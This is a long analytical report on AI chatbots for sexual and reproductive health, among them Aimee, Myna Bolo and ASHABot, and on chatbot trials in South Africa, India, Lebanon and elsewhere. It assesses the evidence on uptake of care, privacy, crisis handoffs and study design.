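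In a chat with Self-Cav that allAfrica printed, Mazibuko first asked what PrEP was, then whether anyone had caught HIV while taking it. The chatbot replied that a small number of people might catch it if they missed doses. She has also asked it about nearby clinics, her headaches and a friend's mental health.

Suppose she now wants to test herself for HIV. She can use a made-up name and choose whether the chatbot writes like a friend or like a nurse. She can also ask for a real nurse, so the service has to make clear which nurse is human. The chatbot explains how to use the test kit. Software can read a photograph of the result, and the chatbot then explains what the result means. She needs a second test to confirm a positive result, and she might want PrEP if the result is negative.

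While she chats, the software picks out facts such as whether she uses condoms and estimates her risk of getting HIV. A nurse sees a summary, the risk score and a list of tasks on a separate screen, and can write to her. The user can also book a clinic visit through the platform. Some Aimee users came back to the chatbot after a visit to ask about instructions or side effects, according to the website Think Global Health.

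AI therefore has both roles here. It assists the nurse by preparing a summary, and the nurse decides what to do. But it replaces a counsellor for anyone who gets all her advice from the chatbot. In *Community Voices at the Centre*, Tata reports for Shout-It-Now that Aimee handled many users' needs alone. Bokolo and colleagues describe the software behind Aimee as an addition to human counselling, but this is true only for users who also see a counsellor.

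### Who can read the chats

Partner organisations such as Shout-It-Now receive summaries without names. Audere pays trained young people to read conversations, with identifying details removed, and suggest better replies. If the software flags a user as high risk, a health worker can contact her using only her phone number. According to allAfrica, the service receives her identity only if she agrees to share it, for example to book a visit.

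The chat is less anonymous than it may feel. A health worker can ring the woman's number, and in a small community her story may reveal who she is. Unless she deletes the chat, it also stays on her phone, where her partner may read it.

Health workers in Bokolo and colleagues' study had the opposite worry, that a woman who came back under a new name would end up with two records and a nurse might miss an earlier warning. Asking for her identity only when she books a visit is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't solve this problem for anyone who never books.

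### What happens in a crisis

Aimee is instructed to refer users to a health worker for serious problems such as sexual assault or thoughts of suicide, according to aidsmap's *Stepping into the AI-driven future of HIV prevention and care* (2025). One user said only in her third conversation that she was thinking of ending her life. Neither aidsmap nor Tata reports whether a health worker reached her.

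Nearly 30% of messages to Aimee arrive outside normal working hours. Tata found that users were more likely to seek emotional support or help in a crisis at those times, when no nurse is available to take over.

Users also tend to ask practical questions first and return days later with something more serious. After a rape, that delay can leave it too late for post-exposure prophylaxis (PEP), medicine that can prevent HIV infection but has to be started within 72 hours. A woman who asks about a late period on Monday and mentions the rape on Friday may have missed the deadline. The chatbot could reduce this risk by mentioning the deadline whenever someone asks about emergency contraception or pregnancy, even if she doesn't say why she is asking.

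Neither Tata nor aidsmap gives figures for how well Aimee recognises danger, or says how long a user waits for a human. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* gives such figures for a different chatbot, Sona. Its software raised an alert in all 58 conversations in which someone was actively thinking about suicide, and in only 2 of 309 others.

Some people in the Sona study were surprised when a clinician contacted them, even though they remembered being warned that this might happen. A surprise call to a shared phone could be dangerous, because a nurse who rings about violence can't know who will answer. The chatbot could ask early whether and when it is safe to call.

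### What Aimee's users did next

Between March and November 2025, 9,310 young people joined Aimee. About half of them, 4,643, had what Tata counts as meaningful contact with the AI. The table shows what those 4,643 did afterwards, and one person can appear in several rows.

| Type of care | Share of those who talked with the AI |
|---|---|
| Any care | 49% |
| HIV test | 45% |
| Screening for sexually transmitted infections | 29% |
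| Screening for tuberculosis | 28% |
| Started or refilled PrEP | 19% |
| Pregnancy test or maternity services | 10% |

Some of this care may have taken place outside a clinic. Think Global Health reports that nearly half of those who chatted with Aimee went on to HIV self-testing, which people can do at home. Self-testing is useful, but someone whose positive result still needs confirming hasn't yet been linked to care. Aimee's software also includes screening questionnaires, so some of the "screening" may have been questions in the chat.

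The PrEP figure combines people starting PrEP with people collecting their next supply. In Bokolo and colleagues' study, which recruited young women through Shout-It-Now, 28% of those who didn't report having HIV were already taking PrEP, so many of Aimee's users may have been taking it already too.

Tata also reports that 93% of users who chatted with a nurse had chatted with the AI first. People who reached a nurse therefore usually started with the AI, as Audere intended, but the percentage doesn't measure how many people the AI sent to a nurse. It could be 93% even if only 100 people had ever reached one.

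These results come from presentation slides, and no full paper seems to have been published by early December 2026. In April, Bokolo and colleagues described Aimee as still under evaluation. AVAC's *AIDS2026 Conference AI Roadmap* (2026) lists AI sessions and posters at that July's international AIDS conference, and none has Aimee in its title.

### Why 45% tested is not an effect of 45 points

The study measured what share of Aimee's users got tested, but not what share of them would have done so without it, so it doesn't show how Aimee affected testing. The share who would have tested anyway could be high, because Shout-It-Now already offered HIV services to young people, and some users may have joined the chatbot because they wanted a test.

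The assumptions in the first column below are invented. The other columns show what each one would mean for the 4,643 women who talked with the AI, about 2,090 of whom tested.

| Would have tested anyway | Effect of Aimee | Extra women tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 points | about 1,160 |
| 35% | 10 points | about 460 |
| 45% | None | 0 |

The effect would be 45 points only if none of these women would otherwise have tested within nine months, which is very unlikely. Even the effect in the middle row would be good for a cheap service, but the study gives no reason to think it more likely than the effect in the last row.

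A bigger study wouldn't solve this problem. Think Global Health cites a US study of more than 155,000 patients in which those who used an AI-supported messaging system were over three times as likely to start PrEP. But people who want PrEP have more reason to answer messages about it.

A fair test would give the chatbot to a random half of interested women immediately and to the rest six months later, then compare the two groups' testing and clinic records. Researchers have already run randomised trials of other chatbots on taboo subjects.

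### Half or a quarter?

allAfrica reported in October 2025 that about a quarter of Aimee and Self-Cav users had been linked to a clinic or health worker. That sounds much worse than 49%, but most of the difference probably comes from who is counted. Tata gives a third figure, 35%, for people who used any of Aimee's main functions, such as self-testing, finding a clinic or asking for a nurse. If these are the 70% of members whom Tata describes as active, all three figures describe almost the same number of women who took up care.

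| Group | People | Took up care | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who joined | 9,310 | about 2,280 | about 25% |
| Used a main function | about 6,520 | about 2,280 | 35% |
| Talked with the AI | 4,643 | about 2,280 | 49% |

The match is only rough evidence, because allAfrica's figure dates from before the study ended and included about 1,100 Self-Cav users. The lowest share is the most useful for a health department deciding whether to pay for the service, since it includes everyone the programme recruited.

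The table also implies that about 1,900 people used a main function without really talking with the AI, and that almost none of them took up care. This is probably because the service often learned about tests and medicines from the chats themselves, and so missed the care that other users received. The AI can't plausibly be persuasive enough to explain the difference. Tata does not say how the study recorded care. If it relied on what women told the chatbot, the 45% also partly measures disclosure, and some users may have said they had tested just to end the reminders.

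### What users told the AI more often than nurses

Morris (2026), in *Beyond the hype*, a presentation for Audere, lists topics that Aimee's users were "significantly more likely" to discuss with the AI than with nurses:

- Relationship problems and break-ups
- Family problems
- Abuse
- Gender-based violence
- Stress at school
- Education
- Employment

aidsmap adds HIV and condom use. Morris doesn't give the numbers or name the statistical test, so there is no way to judge how large the differences were or how the researchers allowed for differences between the two kinds of chat.

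Most users who reached a nurse had already talked with the AI, and the nurses handled clinical tasks and emergencies. A woman who asks a nurse for PrEP has little reason to bring up her exams. Few people are ashamed of needing a job, yet school and employment are on the list, which suggests that users were partly just talking to whoever had time. Shame and fear could still explain why they told the AI more about violence.

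Audere could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new users to start with either the AI or a nurse, with the same opening question and the same amount of time. The nurses would also have to be available to chat at night.

The chats seem to reach some women whom HIV services are missing. Morris reports that about 3% of users of Self-Cav and Coach Mpilo, a related chatbot for HIV patients, showed signs of gender-based violence. Of these, 87% had a gap in HIV testing, more than twice the share among their peers. A handover to a nurse could help this group a lot, but only if the chatbot recognises the signs and the woman agrees to be contacted.

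### Your Path: more confidence, little change in intentions

Audere tested an earlier chatbot, Your Path, under more controlled conditions. In *Acceptability, Usability, and Clinical Appropriateness of an AI-Powered Tool*, Mahlalela, Maboa and colleagues randomly assigned 100 adults in Gauteng province a positive or negative mock HIV result and asked them to imagine they had received it. Participants practised a self-test with the chatbot's help, then discussed the result with it for 10 to 15 minutes. They answered the same questions before and after.

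| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative result: very confident of getting prevention services | 35% | 57% |
| Negative result: very or extremely likely to use them | 82% | 79% |
| Positive result: very confident of finding the money and time for treatment | 29% | 49% |
| Positive result: very or extremely likely to seek it | 81% | 84% |

The rise in confidence was clearest among people with a negative result. For those with a positive result, the change wasn't significant in one of the two statistical tests. Intentions to seek care didn't change significantly in either group, but about 80% already said they were likely to seek it, so there was little room for improvement.

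It makes sense that a chatbot would affect confidence more, because someone who learns where to go and what to ask for feels more able to do it but doesn't want it any more than before. If ignorance stops people from going to a clinic, that confidence might be enough to get them there. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the random assignment doesn't show the chatbot's effect. Some people may also have given more positive answers the second time to please the researchers.

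Nobody had to cope with a real diagnosis, either. Someone who easily says they would start treatment when imagining they have HIV might hide a real positive test for months. Mahlalela and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported having HIV. Three of the researchers worked for Audere.

Bokolo and colleagues found much the same in 97 young women who tried the later software. The women's intentions to use HIV services did not change significantly, although the paper's discussion section describes an increase. People in both studies found the chatbot very easy to use, which is a reason to test it further but is only weak evidence that it leads people to visit a clinic.

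### Comfort, trust and worries about data

The young women in Bokolo and colleagues' focus groups generally preferred the AI to the nurses they had known. One said that a friend would ask how she could do such a thing, while the AI would just give advice. Another said she felt comfortable with the chatbot but did not trust AI, because it has no real feelings. Comfort may be enough for someone to ask a chatbot about condoms, but she might want more than that before relying on it after a positive test.

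In the largest survey of users, *High acceptability, nuanced realities*, Coakley, Maakamedi and colleagues (2026) asked 961 young women about two South African chatbots for HIV prevention and sexual health. Of the women, 94.6% were satisfied and 86.8% trusted the accuracy of the information. People who disliked the chatbots had probably stopped using them and so were less likely to be surveyed.

Coakley and colleagues also held focus groups with 27 peer providers, young women aged 20 to 32 who deliver services to others like them. The providers were more critical of the chatbots than the users were. They wanted more empathy and reassurance, and they worried about what happens to personal data, partly because of their experiences with social media. Providers in rural areas and on the edges of cities worried more about privacy. Clinics may be far away in these areas, so a chatbot could be most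 useful there, even though people are more reluctant to confide in it.

Language and cost can also limit who uses the chatbot. The two Audere studies required participants to understand English, and about three-quarters of the women in Bokolo and colleagues' study had finished high school. Users need a phone and usually have to pay for data. The young women who find it hardest to reach a clinic may also have the most trouble getting access to the chatbot.

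### What the nurses gained

A nurse working with Aimee and Self-Cav told Think Global Health that young women "said different things to Aimee" than they told nurses. Reading about a user's concerns beforehand helped the nurse prepare. If someone wanted PrEP, for example, she knew which information to have ready.

*Breaking barriers* (Govathson, Chetty-Makkan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Your Choice, an even earlier Audere chatbot, with 130 people who used made-up names. One summary from the test describes an unemployed man who didn't always use condoms, didn't know his partner's HIV status and wanted PrEP. It also mentions that he worried about a low sex drive and knew that relying on alcohol was not a good solution. A busy nurse might have learned about his condom use but could easily have missed the rest.

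This is the best evidence in the South African studies for the complementary role, though it isn't strong. The nurse was speaking about real patients, but she is one person and worked for the programme. The health workers in Bokolo and colleagues' study also expected the summaries to help with sensitive subjects, but they had tried the software only on simulated cases, and 23% were concerned about their workflow and about handling more patients. Nobody has measured whether nurses with a summary give better advice or whether more of their patients start PrEP.

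The summaries also raise a consent problem. Many women talk openly to the chatbot because no nurse is there, and a woman who learns only at the clinic that a nurse has read her summary may stop using both the chatbot and the clinic. The chatbot could show each user her summary before a nurse sees it and let her remove anything she doesn't want to share. Nurses would lose some useful details, but women would have a reason to keep talking openly to the chatbot.

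## Women's private health questions in India and Lebanon

Women in India and Lebanon also ask AI about subjects they would find hard to raise with a nurse or doctor. In Mumbai, they can use Myna Bolo, a chatbot from a local women's organisation. In rural Rajasthan, community health workers ask ASHABot about their patients and sometimes about their own mistakes. Students in Lebanon ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

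In both India and Lebanon, some people asked AI questions they were too embarrassed or afraid to ask a person. The main study from each country looked at what people asked and how they felt about it, but didn't measure whether more women got care.

### How Myna Bolo works

The Myna Mahila Foundation has worked on sexual and reproductive health in Mumbai since 2016. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it developed its chatbot. Before the chatbot existed, Myna recruited women door to door in a poor migrant neighbourhood and paid them to write questions about periods, pregnancy and family planning. It tried to train a language model further on such questions and answers, but the model performed poorly and cost too much. Myna then switched to GPT-4 and gave it a collection of medical documents to draw on.

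Women write in Hinglish, which is Hindi in the Roman alphabet mixed with English. The software corrects the spelling, translates the question into English and finds relevant passages in Myna's documents. GPT-4, in the role of an experienced Indian gynaecologist, uses these passages to write an answer. The software then translates the answer back and replaces medical terms with local words.

The chatbot can't prescribe medicines and often advised women to see a doctor. This frustrated the women testing it, who were using it because they had nobody else to ask. Myna responded by offering remote consultations with a doctor.

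### What the testers asked

Deva and colleagues analysed 2,118 questions from December 2023 to March 2024. About 31% concerned contraceptive methods, 26% family planning and 12% sexual health. Only 34 were about abortion. More than a quarter of the questions were very basic, such as what a condom is. One woman wrote that she had just married and did not know how to have sex.

Some women had no one to ask. The Star's *How AI health care chatbots learn* (2024) describes a tester, Thatkare, who had only men at home and learned from the chatbot how to take a contraceptive pill. Others expected a machine to treat them better than clinic staff did. Anand's *How a Chatbot Builds Women's Agency* quotes a woman who said she would use a pregnancy chatbot from the non-profit ARMMAN because "no one would insult me".

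The questions are weak evidence that women confide in Myna Bolo, though, because the testers were paid to ask them. Myna suggested the topics, and its staff supervised the first sessions. One tester said she had never thought about such questions before, so she asked her sister, in-laws and neighbours for ideas. The job seems to have led her to discuss a taboo topic with other people, and some of the questions she typed may have been theirs.

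The questions were also short, averaging 11 words. When one woman asked why someone might not get pregnant, the chatbot asked about her periods, weight and thyroid. She replied that she had no information and just wanted the possible reasons. This resembles the Würzburg finding that people give a machine less detail, but she may not have known the answers or may have been asking about someone else.

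### Answers that missed the context

Some of the chatbot's answers were medically reasonable but didn't help with the woman's actual problem. Others misunderstood the question.

| What the woman wanted to know | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Why she couldn't get pregnant | The chatbot thought she was asking why a baby wouldn't stop crying |
| Whether condoms cause HIV | The answer began with "Yes", then recommended condoms |
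| How to handle family pressure to have a baby soon after marriage | It listed ways to prevent pregnancy |
| Whether she could plan a family without money | It said money didn't matter, but named no free services |
| Whether a 15-year-old can use family planning | It suggested condoms or pills without mentioning that the age of consent is 18 |

Deva and colleagues call the condom answer accurate but a missed chance to correct a myth. The answer may be worse than a missed chance, because a woman could take the "Yes" to mean that condoms cause HIV.

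Language errors are probably the easiest to fix, since Myna keeps adding local words to its dictionary and newer models may understand Hinglish better. Family pressure is harder to address. The newly married woman may already know about contraception and need help deciding what to say to her mother-in-law. Good advice would depend on whether her husband agrees with her, which the chatbot didn't ask.

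The legal question is difficult too. A 15-year-old should know the law, but a blunt warning could scare her away from getting help, especially if someone is abusing her.

### Experiments on what leads women to seek care

Stanford's *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* describes a series of experiments in which researchers from Stanford, Imperial College London and Emory University study Myna Bolo. They want to know whether the chatbot replaces human care or leads more women to seek it. They plan to test the effects of two-way conversation, voice, privacy and the option to contact a clinician.

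*AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India* (Jalota and Moshfegh, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial of up to 4,000 women aged 18 to 45 in low-income parts of Mumbai. All have access to WhatsApp and reported a health problem in the past year. The researchers assign them to four equal groups for three months.

| Group | What the women receive |
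|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Messages | About 30 messages about women's health |
| Text chatbot | The messages and a chatbot on WhatsApp |
| Voice AI | The messages, the chatbot and an AI that calls them and takes their calls |

Comparing the second and third groups will show the effect of the chatbot itself, which the study of Aimee in South Africa could not isolate. If 30% of the women who get only messages seek care and 36% of those who have the chatbot do, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided nearly everyone answers the final survey.

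The voice group's results will be harder to interpret because its AI both speaks and contacts women first, and the trial can't show which of these makes a difference. The four groups also don't differ in privacy or access to a clinician, so the researchers will have to test those separately.

The researchers will record whether women sought help from sources such as clinics, remote doctors, friends and websites. They treat more help-seeking as better in their summary scores. But if women replaced clinic visits with online advice, a combined score might not change, so the separate figures for each source matter more. Fewer clinic visits could be a good result if the chatbot had correctly reassured women with harmless symptoms. The researchers also plan blood tests for anaemia, which don't depend on what women report.

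The Gates Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Powered Chatbot for Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* describes another planned trial, with 400 women, that will compare Myna Bolo with counselling in person and by telehealth. It will measure how quickly women seek and begin treatment. This trial tests AI as a replacement more directly because it compares the chatbot with human counsellors. Neither trial had published results by early December 2026, although the larger one was due to end in September.

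### How ASHABot answers health workers

India has nearly a million ASHAs (accredited social health activists), community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training. They visit families and advise them on pregnancy, child care and contraception, and the government pays them by the task. Auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training, supervise them and usually see them once a week.

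Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, tested a chatbot with 20 ASHAs and 15 supervisors in Rajasthan over 107 days. Microsoft Research developed it with the Indian non-profit Khushi Baby. It works as follows:

1. The health worker asks a question in Hindi on WhatsApp by typing, speaking or tapping one that the chatbot suggests.
2. The software searches a collection of official guidance and other material that doctors have checked.
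3. If it finds the information, GPT-4 writes an answer. If not, the chatbot says it doesn't know and sends the question to several supervisors.
4. Once at least three supervisors have given relevant answers, the software sends the health worker the majority view. If there is a tie or too few answers, it asks more supervisors.
5. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the new information to the collection.

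The AI assists the health worker, who decides what to do with its answer. But supervisors see only the questions the chatbot flags as ones it can't answer, so a wrong answer to any other question goes straight to the health worker.

### Questions that workers kept from their supervisors

Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 18 of the ASHAs and 10 of the supervisors, choosing people who had used the chatbot actively. Some ASHAs avoided asking basic questions because people had scolded them for not knowing the answers. Older ones were embarrassed to ask younger supervisors. One ASHA said she couldn't speak openly to a male doctor about discharge, itching and burning, but could ask the chatbot. A woman may find the courage to tell her health worker about a symptom and still get no help if the worker is too embarrassed to ask anyone about it.

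Another ASHA had mixed up two babies' vaccines on a crowded day. The chatbot told her the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. This reassured her, and she said she would otherwise have kept visiting the babies to check on them. The advice may have been correct, but if health workers report mistakes only to a chatbot, nobody examines the babies or changes whatever led to the mix-up.

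The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, and one woman sent 555 of them. For 59% of the messages, they tapped a question the chatbot had suggested. The message counts are therefore weaker evidence than the interviews of what the ASHAs had been afraid to ask.

Some still held back questions. One ASHA deleted a question about menstruation because she thought the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot was answering. Another didn't ask about domestic violence because she feared a leak could harm the woman's family.

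Ramjee and colleagues describe several of these fears as misunderstandings, but the fear of monitoring was partly justified. Supervisors could not read the ASHAs' conversations, but the researchers and Khushi Baby staff monitored the questions. When the chatbot couldn't answer a spoken question, it also sent supervisors the original recording, and a supervisor might easily recognise the voice of an ASHA she meets every week.

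### Why supervisors rarely answered

The chatbot sent supervisors 264 questions it couldn't answer, and only 19 (7%) led to an agreed reply. Those replies took more than two days on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The supervisors received no pay for this work, and some thought the questions were silly. They also worried about being accountable for wrong advice and about looking ignorant. ASHAs could use the chatbot to reveal what they didn't know in private, but their supervisors had to do so on the record. One supervisor said, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer". Most ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than admit it.

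Supervisors also couldn't ask for missing details. One left a question about walking safely during pregnancy unanswered because the advice depends on the pregnancy, and a wrong answer could cause harm.

Disha Didi, an Indian chatbot for teenage girls, had a similar problem with delays. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap?* reports that counsellors first answered difficult questions by chat, but the girls weren't always available when a counsellor came online. Ipas, the organisation behind the chatbot, later set up a live helpline, open from 7am to 7pm.

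The organisation running ASHABot could likewise pay a few supervisors to be on call. They could ask about the patient and take responsibility for their own advice, while the organisation would be responsible for the chatbot's automatic replies. The existing system depends on unpaid work that supervisors mostly don't do.

### When workers trust the chatbot more than people

ASHAs first tested the chatbot on questions they could already answer, then gradually stopped checking its replies. They liked that it told them when it had no answer. Its messages mentioned the state health ministry, which made it seem official. If its answer differed from a supervisor's, they were more inclined to believe the chatbot.

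That may be reasonable. Before the trial, two doctors gave samples of the chatbot's answers average accuracy scores of 85% and 94%, and supervisors make mistakes too. In the two disagreements that ASHAs reported, Ramjee and colleagues judged the chatbot correct. Both involved the same health worker, who kept her existing beliefs. In one case, her supervisor had confirmed the wrong advice.

But a few correct answers are a poor reason to stop checking. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a health worker who asks it ten questions has about a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes. Familiar questions may also be easier for the chatbot than the ones she needs help with.

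ASHAs can also pass their trust in the chatbot on to families. Two women feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. An ASHA showed them the chatbot's reply that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. Both came for the injection the next morning.

This is the most direct example in these studies of an AI answer leading to care, and it happened through a person the women knew. The same approach would also work with a misleading answer. Ramjee and colleagues warn that official guidance, which the chatbot relies on, may play down the side effects of contraceptives. The chatbot should give the main side effects whenever someone asks about a contraceptive, so that a health worker can't show a woman only the reassuring part.

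Better information may not be enough when relatives object. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a study in which 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan took a call from someone playing a mother who wanted contraception despite her family's resistance. They also practised difficult conversations with a training chatbot. Such practice could help ASHAs respond to the family pressure that Myna Bolo's answer left out.

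### Lebanese students and general chatbots

Many women use a chatbot that no health organisation supervises. *AI chatbots as 'pocket doctors'* (Mina, Ghadban and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 525 female university students in Lebanon, aged 18 to 35, conducted between February and May 2025. The researchers shared the online survey through university mailing lists, student groups and friends, so it probably missed women who are online less. More than half of the respondents were in health-related fields, and 74% had private health cover.

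Of the students, 44% had used AI for menstrual problems, 33% for polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal condition), and 15% for sexually transmitted infections. The table shows their reasons for using chatbots and their concerns about them.

| Reason for using AI | Share | Concern about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 71% | Accuracy | 86% |
| Avoiding embarrassment | 43% | No physical examination | 85% |
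| Saving money | 41% | Poor understanding of context | 75% |
| Fear of judgement | 33% | Privacy | 54% |
| Lack of access to a clinician | 26% | Lack of emotional support | 40% |

Embarrassment was common, but far more students wanted to save time.

Mina and colleagues do not report whether the women then saw a doctor, delayed a visit or did not go. Their survey therefore cannot distinguish a student who asks ChatGPT about an infection and gets treatment the next day from one who never gets treatment. Some US users in the West Health survey had skipped a visit because of AI's answers, but this may differ in Lebanon, where the health system has come close to collapse.

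The chatbot may often replace a search engine rather than a doctor. When asked where they first go for medical advice, 44% of the students chose a health professional, 32% a search engine and 22% a chatbot. Researchers could contact women a month after they asked the chatbot about a symptom, and ask whether they had seen a health professional and whether the chatbot had changed their plans.

Some of the survey's figures are also doubtful. The paper reports that 44% of the students had asked about menstrual problems, but its figures for three groups, divided by how much they use AI, imply 59%. It lists 87% as taking long-term medicines, which is hard to believe of students with an average age of 22.

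### Who else can see the question

For many women, the main threat to privacy is someone at home. A resident of West Bengal told IDR that many households there have only one phone, and that a father may ask why his daughter is searching for information about periods. Disha Didi sends no notifications and asks for little personal information.

The larger Myna Bolo trial sends messages, and in one group the AI calls women. Reminders may lead more women to seek care, but they could also alert a husband who picks up the phone. Women can stop the calls, and the researchers will ask how private the service feels.

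Deleting old chats would help, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Health Care Chatbots Learn* reports that Myna has considered deleting them automatically. But a woman might then lose the instructions for taking her pill. She could instead choose which answers to keep.

Voice messages help women who find reading or typing difficult, but other people can overhear the messages. ASHAs and their supervisors were reluctant to play them aloud for this reason. Women with the least schooling may therefore have less privacy than others.

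Having time alone also matters. *Who Has the Time?* (2025) found that underserved women in India felt that using technology conflicted with their many responsibilities. In Mumbai, testers asked nearly 1,900 of their 2,118 questions between 6am and noon. Deva and colleagues suggest that women had some quiet then, before their families woke up or after everyone else had left for work and school.

General chatbots also usually offer weaker legal confidentiality than a clinic, because a company doesn't normally take on a doctor's duty of confidentiality when a woman asks its chatbot about an infection. Its obligations to her depend mostly on its own terms and on data protection law, which varies by country.

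However, the law doesn't protect a woman's privacy from everyone. A neighbour may see her in the clinic's waiting room, or a receptionist may know her mother. An unmarried student in Beirut who has her own locked phone may have more privacy from her family when she asks ChatGPT about contraception than when she visits the family doctor. But a girl in West Bengal who has to borrow her father's phone may be safer asking a nurse.

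## Controlled trials of whether chatbots on taboo subjects change behaviour

The study of Aimee had no comparison group, but researchers have run controlled trials of other chatbots on taboo subjects. Few of these trials measured what people did afterwards. In the largest, young South African women who used a scripted chatbot about relationships reported slightly less partner violence, although most of the women had stopped answering questions by the time this was measured. In a Hong Kong trial, almost as many men tested themselves for HIV with a chatbot's support as with a human counsellor's.

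Neither of those chatbots used a large language model. As of early December 2026, no randomised trial of a language-model chatbot for HIV, contraception or sexual health in a poorer country appears to have reported whether users visited a clinic or got treatment.

### Six steps from a chat to better health

A trial can measure a chatbot's effect at any of several steps. The table shows these steps for HIV, as an example, and where the studies in this section measured each one.

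| Step | Example | Where studies measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows that PrEP can prevent HIV | Lesotho |
| Intention | She says she will ask for it | Japan, South Africa (Big Sis) |
| Disclosure | She tells a nurse that her partner won't use condoms | None |
| Visit, test or other help | She goes to a clinic or tests herself | Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, Hong Kong, South Africa (ChattyCuz) |
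| Treatment | She starts PrEP | United States |
| Health or safety | She remains free of HIV | South Africa (ChattyCuz) |

The first two steps are easy to measure because the chatbot can ask the questions itself. Measuring later steps usually requires clinic records or months of follow-up, so there is much less evidence about them.

### Knowledge and intention

Nthabi is an animated nurse-midwife who talks to young women in Lesotho about health, and they choose their replies from a menu. *Change in sexual and reproductive health knowledge among young women* (2024) calls its study of Nthabi a clinical trial, but the study had no comparison group. The researchers enrolled 172 women and tested their knowledge before and after each topic.

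Correct answers about folic acid, a vitamin that reduces the risk of birth defects, rose from 45.3% to 71.6%. Correct answers about family planning, a more taboo subject, rose only from 85.5% to 89.9%, as most women already knew the answers. About 80 women answered the folic acid questions before the lesson and about 30 afterwards, and those who stayed may have been better informed from the start. This can't explain all of the gain, because 10 women knew the recommended dose before the lesson and 21 knew it afterwards, so at least 11 must have learned it in between.

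Few of the women could have used Nthabi without the researchers' help. Only eight ran it on their own phones, and the other 152 users borrowed tablets.

A comparison group can considerably change how effective a chatbot appears. *Chatbots That Deliver Contraceptive Support* (Mills, Mangone and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 sources covering 16 chatbots, none of which generated its own answers. The strongest study was a randomised trial in Japan of 927 women planning a pregnancy. One group used a chatbot about fertility, another read a document with the same information, and a third read about the national pension system.

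Mills and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had no effect on women's intention to use contraception. However, women who used it were more likely to plan to take the pill after giving birth than women who read about pensions, and less likely than women who read the fertility document. So the information made a difference, but the chatbot was a worse way to deliver it than the document. Some women found chatting burdensome and would have preferred something to read.

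These women may have had little to be embarrassed about. A chatbot could have a larger advantage over a leaflet when a woman is afraid to ask a question, but the Japanese trial didn't test this. The larger Myna Bolo trial in Mumbai will come closer to testing it, since it compares a chatbot with plain messages about women's health.

### Referrals that few people used

In Kenya, the non-profit Population Services International gave 1,000 vouchers for local sexual health services to chatbot users who said they wanted to go. According to Mills and colleagues, nobody redeemed one. Some people may have gone without showing the voucher, but the result is a reason not to count intentions as visits.

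A family planning chatbot in Côte d'Ivoire did better. It asks a woman what matters to her in a contraceptive, such as predictable periods, and recommends two or three methods (Little, Prata and colleagues, 2024, *Mixed-methods, cross-sectional assessment of a client-facing, family planning counseling chatbot*). Women in the Abidjan area could then get a code for free initial services at certain clinics. In six months, the chatbot had 2,081 users and issued 959 codes, of which women redeemed 84 (9% of the codes and 4% of the users).

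The 4% counts only codes that women used at particular clinics, so it is not directly comparable with the 49% of Aimee's users who took up care. Nearly half of the Ivorian users who answered a survey question about contraception were already using it, so many did not need an appointment.

A redeemed code is better evidence than a stated intention, but Little and colleagues had no control group, and some of the 84 women might have gone to a clinic anyway. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* (Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with the same problem. About 10% of its 425 users booked a clinic appointment, but a booking doesn't show that the user attended.

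A chatbot can also attract many users but reach few people from some groups. SnehAI, an Indian chatbot for young people, exchanged more than 8 million messages with about 135,000 users in five months. Mills and colleagues report that 93% of the users were male, which SnehAI's researchers attributed to the shame young women face over sexual health.

### A South African trial on partner violence

The largest trial tested ChattyCuz, a WhatsApp chatbot about relationships. In 2021, researchers recruited 19,643 South African women aged 18 to 24 through Facebook advertisements and randomly assigned them to four groups.

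In the game version, ChattyCuz plays an older cousin. She asks questions about power and control in relationships, responds to each answer and helps the user plan for her safety. The user collects "Squad Members" as rewards. In the story version, a character called Sandiswa sends voice notes about her troubled relationship and asks the user what she should do. A third group used a chatbot that gave basic information about sex. The control group only answered the study's questions.

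The table shows how many women in each group answered the first main set of questions, about attitudes to men and women. It also shows how much more each chatbot group supported equality than the control group, in standard deviations.

| Group | Share of all women | Answered the attitude questions | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 98% | – |
| Sex information | 20% | 24% | 0.10 |
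| Game | 30% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Story | 30% | 60% | 0.20 |

The game's effect is modest. A randomly chosen woman from the game group would score higher than one from the control group about 58% of the time.

Three months after assignment, the researchers asked about partner violence in the past month. In the control group, 62% of women reported some, compared with about 55% in the game group, while the story made no difference.

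The broad definition of violence included psychological and technological abuse, which accounted for most of the reduction. Physical or sexual violence fell by only 2%, which could easily be chance. One question was whether the woman was afraid that her partner might share a sexual photo of her. A woman could answer this differently because she felt more confident, even if her partner hadn't changed.

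A more serious problem is that most of the women assigned to the game didn't answer the questions on violence. Of about 5,900, only 1,043 did, or about 18%. Suppose the game had no effect and 62% of the women in that group had experienced violence. If 16% of those women and 21% of the others answered, about 55% of the answers would report violence. A small difference in response rates could therefore produce the whole result.

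The researchers adjusted for differences they had measured, such as age and mental health at the start, but couldn't adjust for things they hadn't asked about, such as whether a violent partner checked the woman's phone. Their estimated reduction of 5 to 9 percentage points also looks too precise. With 1,043 answers in the game group, chance alone would normally give a margin of error of at least 3 points either way.

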